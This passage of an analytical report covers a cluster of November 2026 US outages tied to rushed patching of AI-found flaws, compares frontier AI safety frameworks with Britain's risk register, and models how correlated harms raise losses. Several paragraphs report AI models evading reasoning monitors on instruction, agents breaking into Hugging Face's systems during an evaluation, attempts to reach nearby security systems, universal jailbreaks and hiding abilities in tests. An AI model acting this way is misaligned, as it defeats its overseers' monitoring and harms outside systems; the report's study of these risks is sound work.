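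Frequent changes to response plans make it harder to learn from the last exercise. The Department of Homeland Security released a new national response plan in January 2005, three months before TOPOFF 3, and some participants went back to the old one when the exercise became confusing. Much of the experience of running the exercises was also held by a contractor that had worked on them since the second round, and the inspectors warned that the government would lose that experience if the contractor left.

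Private companies have fewer outsiders checking on them than government agencies do. The repeated failures in TOPOFF are public because Congress ordered the exercises and inspectors could write about them. If OpenAI or Anthropic found the same weakness in two exercises in a row, the public would learn of it only if the company chose to publish it or an employee spoke to a reporter.

Sometimes the people who need to fix the problems an exercise reveals are too busy with a real emergency. In two of their 14 recommendations, the inspectors asked FEMA to define who does what under the national plan and to keep training officials to use it. FEMA did not respond, because it was dealing with Hurricane Katrina.

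## Six days of outages in the United States in November 2026

Between Thursday 12 and Tuesday 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email, air traffic control, several banks, an airline, a classified government network and Apple's online services all failed, and for several days Americans did not know whether they were under attack. Officials found no coordinated attack. Some of them indirectly blamed AI, saying that AI tools had found so many security flaws that organisations were breaking their own systems in the hurry to fix them. If so, AI was a common cause, meaning an underlying condition that made several failures more likely at the same time. The evidence for this explanation is good for one of the outages and poor for the two largest.

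### What failed

Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software, failed first. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report, says the disruption lasted almost 24 hours, from 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, November 12, to 11:10 a.m. on Friday. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) says it reached 74 countries. *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, says more than 450 million users could not send or receive email. That is probably an overstatement, since the severity varied by region and hour and some users may have kept partial access.

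Microsoft (2026) published the final report on 20 November. The fault was in its gateway servers, which handle users' connections to their mailboxes. An update in July had introduced a defect that made these servers freeze under heavy load, but nothing triggered it until 12 November. That day, planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft regards that combination as normal, and without the defect the servers would have handled the load.

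When the first servers froze, the service automatically sent their traffic to others. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), which summarises a story in The Register, reports that the gateways had been running with 14 per cent less capacity and that more than 80 per cent of the affected servers stopped responding. So the rerouting, which was meant to cover for a few lost servers, spread the failure, much as each power plant that shut down in Texas increased the load on the others.

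On Friday 13 November, about four hours after the email disruption ended, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) calls it the longest such halt in 25 years. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the agency's own account. About 1,000 connection attempts were hitting the FAA's telecommunications network every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Some frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the halt.

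The excess traffic came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then turned off the broadcast function, which sends a message to many devices at once, on the routers where the problem began and on about 60 similar ones. It blamed the age of its network and said the failure showed the need to modernise. That explanation suits an agency that wants money for new equipment, but it omits that L3Harris was installing new equipment at one of the two sites. Sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* described an update that caused a reboot and then a crash. This is compatible with the FAA's account, and the agency was still looking for the root cause when it issued its statement.

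Workday, which makes human-resources software, went down on the same Friday. On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble reaching their accounts or moving money. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its internal systems. According to the security journalist Zack Whittaker, the bug froze balances and delayed transactions for a couple of hours. United Airlines also lost an internal tool that day for calculating the weight of departing aircraft. It could not dispatch flights without the tool, but fixed the problem in about an hour (Whittaker, 2026, *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*).

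On Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for American intelligence, lost the internal network it uses for classified information. The agency said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Apple's App Store, music and payment services also failed that day, and Apple blamed an internal update. The hotel company Marriott had trouble with sign-ins to its website and app.

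### How finding more flaws can cause more outages

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, such as read private files. The program's maker fixes it by issuing a patch, which is replacement code that every user then has to install. For most of the history of software, few people had the skill to find flaws, and this limited how many were found. AI models can now search code for flaws much faster than people can, and software makers and users run these models on their own systems to find flaws before attackers do.

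The number of patches has grown accordingly. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing CNBC, that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

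Organisations can't take the extra work slowly, because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the new code with the old, see what the maker changed, and learn how to break into systems that still run the old version. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI models to do this. This has made it more dangerous to delay installing a patch, and organisations usually delay because they are testing it.

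Testing matters because programs depend on one another in ways that their owners have often forgotten. A patch may change behaviour that another program relies on. Installing it may also mean restarting a machine that has run for years, and the restart can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Careful organisations therefore try a patch on a copy of the system first. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, told Forlini that there isn't always time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that a tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break.

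More patches would mean more failures, even if each patch were as safe as before. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 170 has a 16 per cent chance of at least one breakage, and one that installs 1,400 has a 75 per cent chance. The real numbers of patches are smaller, because nobody uses every Microsoft product. But less testing would also make each patch riskier, and AI may not help much with this. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not as good at writing fixes as it is at exploiting flaws.

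### Which outages the patches explain

The claim that rushed patching caused the outages came mainly from Washington. The Washington Sun reported on 17 November, citing three people familiar with private conversations, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed patches for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the argument publicly, and his spokesperson told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA and the "banking outages". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, confirmed the claim for the NSA. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages but did not say which ones.

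| Outage | Owner's public explanation | What others say about patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Defect in a July update | Microsoft denies that AI was the cause |
| Air traffic control | Flood of data on an old network | The FAA gives another explanation |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Warner's spokesperson blames patches; so did bank executives, in private |
| NSA | Routine maintenance | Clayton and Warner's spokesperson blame patches; so did NSA officials, in private |
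| Apple | Internal update | No specific claim |

Clayton's account is by far the strongest, because he named the system that failed and the patches involved. The patches fixed flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many of the world's websites, and an alert in October had told organisations to install them. Clayton told Fox that some machines then did "not come back up". The NSA's phrase "routine maintenance" does not conflict with this, because organisations usually install patches during maintenance. Gil (2026), in *AI May Be Breaking Everything*, adds a Reuters report that AI had found the PHP flaws, which links the agency's network outage to an AI discovery.

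The evidence that patches caused the bank outages is incomplete. Warner's spokesperson did not say which patches or flaws were involved. JPMorgan Chase's "software bug" might be a side effect of a patch or might have been in the code for years, and the bank has not publicly tied the outage to patching. The executives who reportedly blamed patches when speaking to Congress had a motive to do so, since a bank that breaks its systems while protecting customers looks better than one that maintains them badly. Arora's company sells security products, so a surge in patches is good for its business. They may still be right, but the claim about the banks needs support from a technical report like Microsoft's.

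Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", which rules out an AI system as the direct cause but leaves open an indirect role. The defect arrived in a July fix for the company's network, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that Microsoft has not said what the fix was for. It could have been a response to a security flaw, and AI could have found that flaw. But a rush to patch in November does not explain the outage, because Microsoft's final report describes a failure to catch a mistake in July. The defect then went unnoticed for four months until an unlucky combination of loads triggered it.

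The FAA's outage fits the theory least well. It involved a new router on an old network, and no official has said that the router was installed to fix a security flaw. Some people suspected SMART, an AI system the FAA had begun using. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency ruled it out on the night of the halt. The FAA later explained that SMART collects data and does not feed the air traffic control system.

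The theory explains one outage well and may explain the trouble at the banks. The outages did not share a faulty component. They happened days apart, and the known causes were in Microsoft's gateways, the FAA's routers and the NSA's patched machines. The organisations may all have been under pressure to make more changes with less time to test them. That would raise the number of failures in any month, but it would not explain why these failures fell in the same six days. For example, installing the PHP patches had already caused scattered small outages and delays, and the alert had gone out weeks before the NSA's network failed.

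Steinhauer accepts that patches are breaking things but doesn't see this as a failure. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. The attack on Ireland's health service supports his comparison. It began on a computer with out-of-date antivirus software and took four months to recover from, while most of the November outages whose length is known lasted hours. His forecast is harder to judge. On 17 November, the day the NSA's network went down, the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install an urgent patch for Java, another widely used programming language, to fix a flaw that a company had found using AI.

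### Coincidence, old systems and attention

Officials repeatedly said that the outages were unconnected. The Trump administration reported "zero" indication of a link or of criminal involvement. Clayton denied seeing signs of a coordinated attack, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was no reason to think the incidents were linked (Ibbetson 2026, *Inside the secret briefings*). Rubio's statement is hard to reconcile with Clayton's and Warner's remarks about patches, unless "linked" means only that one person or one fault caused all the outages. Officials seem to have meant that no single person or fault was responsible, which the evidence supports.

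Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, made the message more confusing. He told Fox News that he believed "the SI", or super intelligence, was behind the failures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). Someone who heard only that remark could reasonably have concluded that a machine was attacking the country. On Tuesday 17 November he told reporters that he was 98 per cent certain it was not a cyberattack, and that people were putting new technology on top of very old computer systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). The next day he told a House committee that officials had seen nothing to show that the incidents were related.

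Whittaker had a simpler explanation for the cluster. He argued that airlines and other critical industries have put off replacing old systems for decades and have laid off many of the people who understood them, while the US government cut its own technical staff in 2025. He also argued that after a big outage people watch for the next one, so a minor failure that would normally go unnoticed becomes national news. His best evidence is that Microsoft's previous big outage, in September 2026, lasted longer than the one in November but got much less mainstream attention.

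Whittaker published this on the morning of 17 November, and his list of outages omits the NSA's, which has the clearest link to patches. But old systems and rushed patches are largely compatible explanations, because an untested patch is most likely to break a neglected system that nobody left understands. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, also separated ancient systems such as the FAA's from a second set of problems that involve AI. Her division fits the known causes better than any single explanation.

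Whether this many outages in six days is unusual depends on how often large ones happen, and there are too few comparisons on record to settle it. Whittaker did not know whether there had been more than usual. The halt to flights was rare, only the second nationwide one since 2001, but airline failures like United's have happened several times in the past year or so. For the other outages, the answer depends heavily on the assumed rate. Suppose 100 outages a year are serious enough to make national news, and they happen independently. If each year is divided into six-day blocks, a block with seven or more outages would occur about once in 11 years. At 200 outages a year, about three such blocks would occur every year.

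As Whittaker says, the threshold for national news also changes. Marriott's sign-in trouble would probably not have made a list of national outages in a quiet week, so counting the failures that journalists reported after 12 November exaggerates the cluster. But if the rush to patch doubled the rate of outages from 100 to 200 a year, the same arithmetic would make clusters of seven about 30 times as common, even if no two failures were connected. The cluster could therefore be a coincidence that AI made more likely. Testing this would require several years of outage records, collected under a fixed rule, with a technical cause for each outage.

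### The strain on responders and the public

The November outages mostly fall short of a compound crisis, because each owner repaired its own system with its own engineers and suppliers. Microsoft was still clearing delayed email when the FAA halted flights, but there is no sign that either repair slowed the other. The demands did overlap at the security firms that organisations call when they suspect a break-in. According to McMillan, relentless AI-driven attacks and the large number of patches had given those firms so much work that they were turning business away. Ireland's health service engaged such a firm within hours in 2021, but an organisation in the same position in November 2026 might have had to call several. McMillan's remark does not show that any victim went without help, but it suggests that these firms had little capacity left even before any large attack.

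The work inside organisations also fell on overlapping groups of people. The IT staff who install patches also have to restore failed systems and help work out whether an intruder was responsible, and many were already losing sleep over the patches. Each suspicious outage takes some of them away from patching, which leaves other flaws open for longer.

The public was alarmed, even though most of the disruption was brief. Doug Madory, who studies internet traffic at the technology company Infoblox, described the 36 hours up to Tuesday as "hysteria". A friend of Iain Mulholland, Salesforce's security chief, asked him whether she should change all her passwords. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the outages set off panic buying, which can empty shops that the outages did not affect. So some of the panic in the scripts that Lawson criticises did occur, but no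 enemy had caused the failures that led to it.

People had some reason to suspect an attack. In written testimony on 18 November, Mullin said that hackers linked to Iran had been targeting American transport, health care, water, energy and finance since the conflict with Iran began earlier that year, usually with small and local effects. A failed repair can also look much like an attack to outsiders, and sometimes to insiders. In a denial-of-service attack, hackers overload a system by flooding it with traffic. Whittaker recalls one against Dyn, a company that many websites relied on, that made Reddit and Spotify unreachable. The FAA also saw a sudden flood of connection attempts on 13 November, and identified the router as the suspect only after it traced the traffic to two of its own sites. The White House had already said on the day of the halt that it had no indication of a "nefarious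 act".

The Microsoft outage also disrupted Microsoft Defender, which many organisations use to spot intruders, and Intune, which they use to manage staff computers. Organisations that relied on these services had less information about their own networks when they most wanted to know whether someone was inside. An attacker could have benefited from the outage without causing it, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

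In November 2026, many people suspected an attack when they saw ordinary failures, whereas staff and contractors in Ireland had explained away signs of a real attack. If failed repairs are frequent, staff could eventually repeat the Irish mistake, because after tracing ten outages to bad patches they may be slower to suspect another cause for the eleventh.

On 24 November, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that hackers had breached a CIA system that handles publicly available intelligence. The breach involved no classified information, and it was not clear who was responsible. It does not contradict officials' earlier assurances, which were only that the outages were not attacks. The news came a week after those assurances, when the FAA had not yet published a root cause and the banks had not yet published a technical account of what went wrong.

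## How AI safety frameworks and risk registers separate the harms

The outages of November 2026 would have been hard to place in any AI company's safety policy, because these policies concentrate on models that help attackers or act against their operators. If AI contributed to the outages, it did so by helping defenders find flaws. The policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which model capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the point at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). AI laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on company frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

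### Four lists of dangers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The newest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its framework in September 2025. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The table shows which dangers each document covers.

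| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Tracked | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Handled elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| AI acting against its operators | Threshold | Under research | Yes | Yes |
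| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Yes | Not a separate risk |

All four frameworks have a category for chemical and biological weapons but differ on almost everything else. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, the most common element of the overlapping crises in Ireland, San Diego and Costa Rica. Its regular risk reports must cover the dangers that have thresholds and can also cover others.

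OpenAI classifies manipulation differently in its own safety framework and in the one it wrote for regulators. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and into the company's rules for model behaviour and political campaigning. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gave harmful manipulation its own risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) explains that the newer document applies its approach to legal requirements, including the EU code, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Another developer's policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), also uses the code's four risks as its main categories and adds a step for finding further ones.

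The companies also set high thresholds for harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" as something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The attack on Ireland's health service would not have met either definition.

### From threshold to safeguard

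OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category it tracks. A model reaches High in biology if it can help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert make a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. Google DeepMind similarly sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company's framework requires better protection against theft of the model and a written argument that release is safe.

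Until February 2026, Anthropic listed the safeguards that each level of capability required and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Now, at each threshold, it must make a strong argument that the danger is contained, and it separates what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For weapons that need no new science, it promises to keep filters that block dangerous requests, checks on trusted users and security against theft. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. It reasons that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

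On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical capabilities, the top threshold in its cybersecurity category (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

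A model is Critical in this category if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested this. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and it turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

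On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical and identified two routes to harm, a malicious user and a model that takes unauthorised actions of its own. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI used monitors that check the model's reasoning and behaviour and can stop a task. It also gave Astra and Sol very hard tasks with tempting security systems nearby. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

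OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. It held back some larger training runs for longer, restarted the main one on 28 August, and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model is rated Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI did not announce that Astra was Critical until it also judged the safeguards sufficient, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the rule to halt ever applied.

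OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports one setback. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and it could sometimes evade the monitors that read this reasoning when testers told it to. OpenAI's other evidence suggests that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol, so this doesn't make it the more dangerous model. But the ability that worries OpenAI arrived at the same time as this weakness in its monitoring.

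All the tests that OpenAI described measured the model or its safeguards, which a developer can examine on its own, but OpenAI has no obvious way to test how many break-ins the outside security firms could handle in one week. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was under way, so the rules may soon change.

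### Where one danger affects the others

Anthropic and OpenAI do recognise that dangers can interact, chiefly when one capability speeds up the others or weakens the company's control over them. Anthropic is clearest about automated AI research, warning of a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". That would make automated research a shared cause of several harms.

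Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if one year brings as much AI progress as two otherwise would have, for reasons that probably involve automation. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the question with access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that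 its newest model did not meet the threshold.

If Anthropic is right about the pace, its separate assessments will also go out of date faster. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and if progress doubled in speed, six months would bring as much change as a year did before. The company must also publish an extra analysis, though, when it releases a significantly more capable model.

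Anthropic also promises an "overall risk assessment" in each of these reports, but its policy gives no method for combining the separate ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organized by threat model, starting with misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The policy lets Anthropic send different sections to different outside reviewers according to their expertise. When a report needs a full review, every section must be reviewed by someone independent, but no single reviewer has to read them all.

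OpenAI links its categories more explicitly. It warns that a model with strong hacking skills that could also work alone for long periods might escape its restrictions and so "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Working alone for long periods, or long-range autonomy, is one of OpenAI's research categories, which it studies but does not yet track with thresholds. Some of these categories are included because progress in them could undermine the safeguards for the tracked dangers. For instance, a model that can hide its abilities during tests would make both the biology and cyber results unreliable. If a model with long-range autonomy also reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment.

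These rules deal with combinations inside one model. The EU code comes closer to addressing a compound crisis, in which harms combine in the outside world. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the code lists "compounding or cascading" among the traits that help developers select risks, along with speed and difficulty of reversal. It also expects developers to model how a risk from their model could become real harm. A developer could use this modeling to study how a cyberattack might worsen an epidemic. But the code asks for separate tiers for each risk, so finding such a link would not by itself trigger a safeguard.

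### The pandemic Britain planned for

Governments divide risks similarly, and Britain has had an official inquiry into how well that worked. Its National Security Risk Assessment is secret, but the government publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after excluding very unlikely ones. They score its likelihood and impact from one to five. A likelihood of one means a chance below 0.2 per cent, and five means above 25 per cent. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for deliberate attacks. The impact score runs from minor to catastrophic and reflects deaths, economic cost, damage to essential services and other effects.

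The scores for likelihood and impact place each risk on a grid, so ministers can compare a flood with a terrorist attack. The 2023 register described 89 risks and put a pandemic in the highest row for impact, with a 5 to 25 per cent chance and up to 840,000 deaths. But the grid has no square for two mid-level risks that happen together. The register also treated AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, so it did not score AI on the grid as an emergency.

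In the 2017 risk register, British planners expected a flu pandemic to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and a new infectious disease to kill up to 100. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, but it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, a toll within the range expected for flu. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario, influenza, and had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease rather than stopping its spread.

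Most of this criticism is about planning too narrowly for one kind of event, as ERCOT did when it set its worst case for the winter of 2021. Better pandemic scenarios would have answered it without combining a pandemic with anything else. But the Inquiry also found that officials had not dealt adequately with the connections between risks. It asked the government to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, to analyse fully how different risks could combine to worsen an emergency, and to take account of the country's actual capacity to respond.

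The government replied in January 2025. It broadly accepted the criticism, pointed to changes it had already made to its methods, and promised a national pandemic exercise, which took place that autumn. The register it published that January still used a worst-case scenario for each risk. The government had reason to keep these scenarios, since hospitals and fire services need a definite one to work out how many beds or engines to prepare. But they cause trouble when each service plans for its own scenario as though the others were not happening.

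### The case for keeping harms apart

OpenAI makes the fullest argument for separate categories. It tracks a capability only if a test can measure it and there is a plausible path from it to harm. The harm must also be severe, out of reach with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Frameworks separate harms mainly because each harm needs its own test. A biologist can judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and a security researcher can check whether its code breaks through a browser's security, but nobody has a comparable test for a biological attack during a cyberattack. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it divided an older category, model autonomy, into three, partly because the tests for self-improvement differed from the others. A developer could argue for years about whether it had reached a vague threshold, and the companies at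 Seoul agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a threshold has been breached.

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This category comes closest to covering several dangers at once, and it has been the hardest to define. Anthropic also wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. A longer document that covered every combination of harms might get less attention from the people who have to carry it out.

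Another argument is that safeguards against each harm also protect against their combination. If a model refuses to help make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, a person who plans to do both gets no help with either, and nobody has to estimate how bad the two would be together. This argument is strong when one developer's model is the only source of help and its safeguards work.

Separate thresholds for each harm don't guarantee that the safeguards will fail separately. A universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's restrictions on many subjects, could open up biology and hacking at the same time. Stealing the model would do the same, since a thief could remove the protections. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat these as real possibilities. Anthropic said in 2025 that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people unguarded access to weapons knowledge, and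 OpenAI uses automated attackers to search for such jailbreaks before a release.

The argument also covers only deliberate misuse of protected models. An attacker might use one company's model for the break-in and another's for the false news reports that follow, or use a model that anyone can download. A shared supplier can also fail without being attacked. Refusals would not have prevented the NSA's outage, which began with patches that its staff were right to install.

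### Proposals for assessing harms together

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want developers to test capabilities in combination. Their example is an attacker who uses a highly autonomous model to help with a cyberattack. Their definition of an intolerable risk includes severe harm from a chain of related events or from "cascading, secondary, or simultaneous failures" of advanced models. They also recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a developer acts before it is sure the danger has arrived.

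Testing a model's skills in combination is a modest extension of what companies already do, and OpenAI's concern about hacking and autonomy shows that some of them see the need. It would catch a model that is harmless when each of two skills is tested alone but dangerous when it can use both, though it would reveal little about two groups of attackers who each use one skill in the same week. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a model's capability is an imperfect stand-in for risk, which also depends on who uses the model and what else is happening.

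Mapping the pathway from hazard to harm could bring more of the outside world into a risk assessment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The study treats this path as a straight line from misuse to harm, but its other categories allow for feedback loops and second-order effects, such as political unrest after mass unemployment. To describe a compound crisis, an analyst would have to extend the path, so that mass injury fills the hospitals and full hospitals become the starting point for a ransomware attack. The analyst would need facts about hospitals that AI developers don't have.

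*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal method. Nuclear and space engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could end in disaster and to estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Wisakanto and colleagues object that AI companies test a selection of familiar dangers and often leave their assumptions unwritten. The proposed method makes assessors look systematically for hazards, follow each one through connected systems in society and record the reasons for every estimate. Because there have been few AI disasters to count, assessors choose broad probability bands, such as a tenfold range, instead of exact figures. A workbook gathers the results into one report card.

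The method has an advantage over the present frameworks because it was designed for risks that spread from one system to another. But a report card that adds up separate estimates can still omit the effects of two harms occurring together, unless an assessor has included that combination as a scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues also accept that the comparison with nuclear engineering is imperfect. An engineer can calculate a power station's chance of failure from its parts, but nobody can do this with a modern AI model, which may also fail in ways its designers never listed.

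The number of combinations is a practical problem for all of these proposals. Raman and colleagues use eight categories of risk, which make 28 pairs. The 89 risks in Britain's register make 3,916 pairs, without counting combinations of three or more. Assessors would have to choose a small number of pairs, and likelihood alone would be a poor guide, because a rare pair of risks that need the same specialists may be worse than a common pair that don't.

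## When treating harms separately understates the risk

Nobody can study all 3,916 pairs of risks in Britain's register, so assessors need a way to choose which pairs to study. If two harms do the same damage together as they would in separate years, modelling them separately doesn't distort the total. The following example uses invented numbers to show when this is true and how wrong the total can be when it isn't.

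### Three harms and a bad year

Suppose a large cyberattack, a disease outbreak and a wave of fraud each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in a country in any year. If the three are independent, two or more happen in 2.8 per cent of years.

Now suppose that one year in ten is a bad year, perhaps because attackers have a new AI model and defenders have not caught up. Each harm has a 55 per cent chance in a bad year and a 5 per cent chance in any other year. The average is still 10 per cent (a tenth of 55 plus nine-tenths of 5). Although no harm causes another, their shared cause gives any two of them a correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 1 means they always happen together.

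| | Independent | One bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Years with no harm, per cent | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Years with one harm, per cent | 24.3 | 15.5 |
| Years with two harms, per cent | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Years with all three, per cent | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Expected yearly loss if every harm costs 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected yearly loss if each further harm costs 5 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Two or more harms now happen in 6.4 per cent of years, and all three happen about 17 times as often as before. Years with no harm also become more common, rising from 73 to 78 per cent.

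The expected loss is the average annual loss over many years. If each harm causes a loss of 1 when it happens, the expected loss is 0.30 a year in both cases. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the general rule that the expected total of several losses is the sum of their expected values, whether or not the losses are independent, as long as no loss is counted twice. Three teams could therefore each model one harm correctly, without consulting one another, and add their results to get the right total.

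Modelling harms separately gives the right average loss only if the losses simply add, and they don't when the loss from one harm depends on what else is happening. For example, if the first harm in a year causes a loss of 1 and each later one causes a loss of 5 because responders are already busy, then two harms cause a loss of 6 and three cause a loss of 11. The expected annual loss is 0.42 if the harms are independent and 0.62 if they cluster in bad years.

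The expected number of harms is 0.30 a year in both cases. If the harms are independent, 0.27 of these are the first of their year and only 0.03 come later, when each causes a greater loss. With bad years, the split is 0.22 and 0.08. The three teams' total of 0.30 is too low because it leaves out both the extra loss from overlaps that happen by chance and the common cause that makes overlaps more frequent.

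These results depend on the figure of 5, which nobody has measured. If each further harm added a loss of 2, the expected losses would be 0.33 and 0.38, and most planners could accept the error. The real cases show that the extra loss exists, since Puerto Rico got less from a warehouse that Hurricane Irma had emptied. They don't give a multiplier for a cyberattack during an epidemic.

Modelling the harms together also raises the estimated benefit of prevention. A team that modelled only the cyberattack would estimate that stopping it reduces the expected loss by 0.10 a year. In the version of the example with bad years and overlaps that increase losses, stopping it reduces the expected loss from 0.62 to 0.33, nearly three times as much, because responders are then less busy when the other two harms occur.

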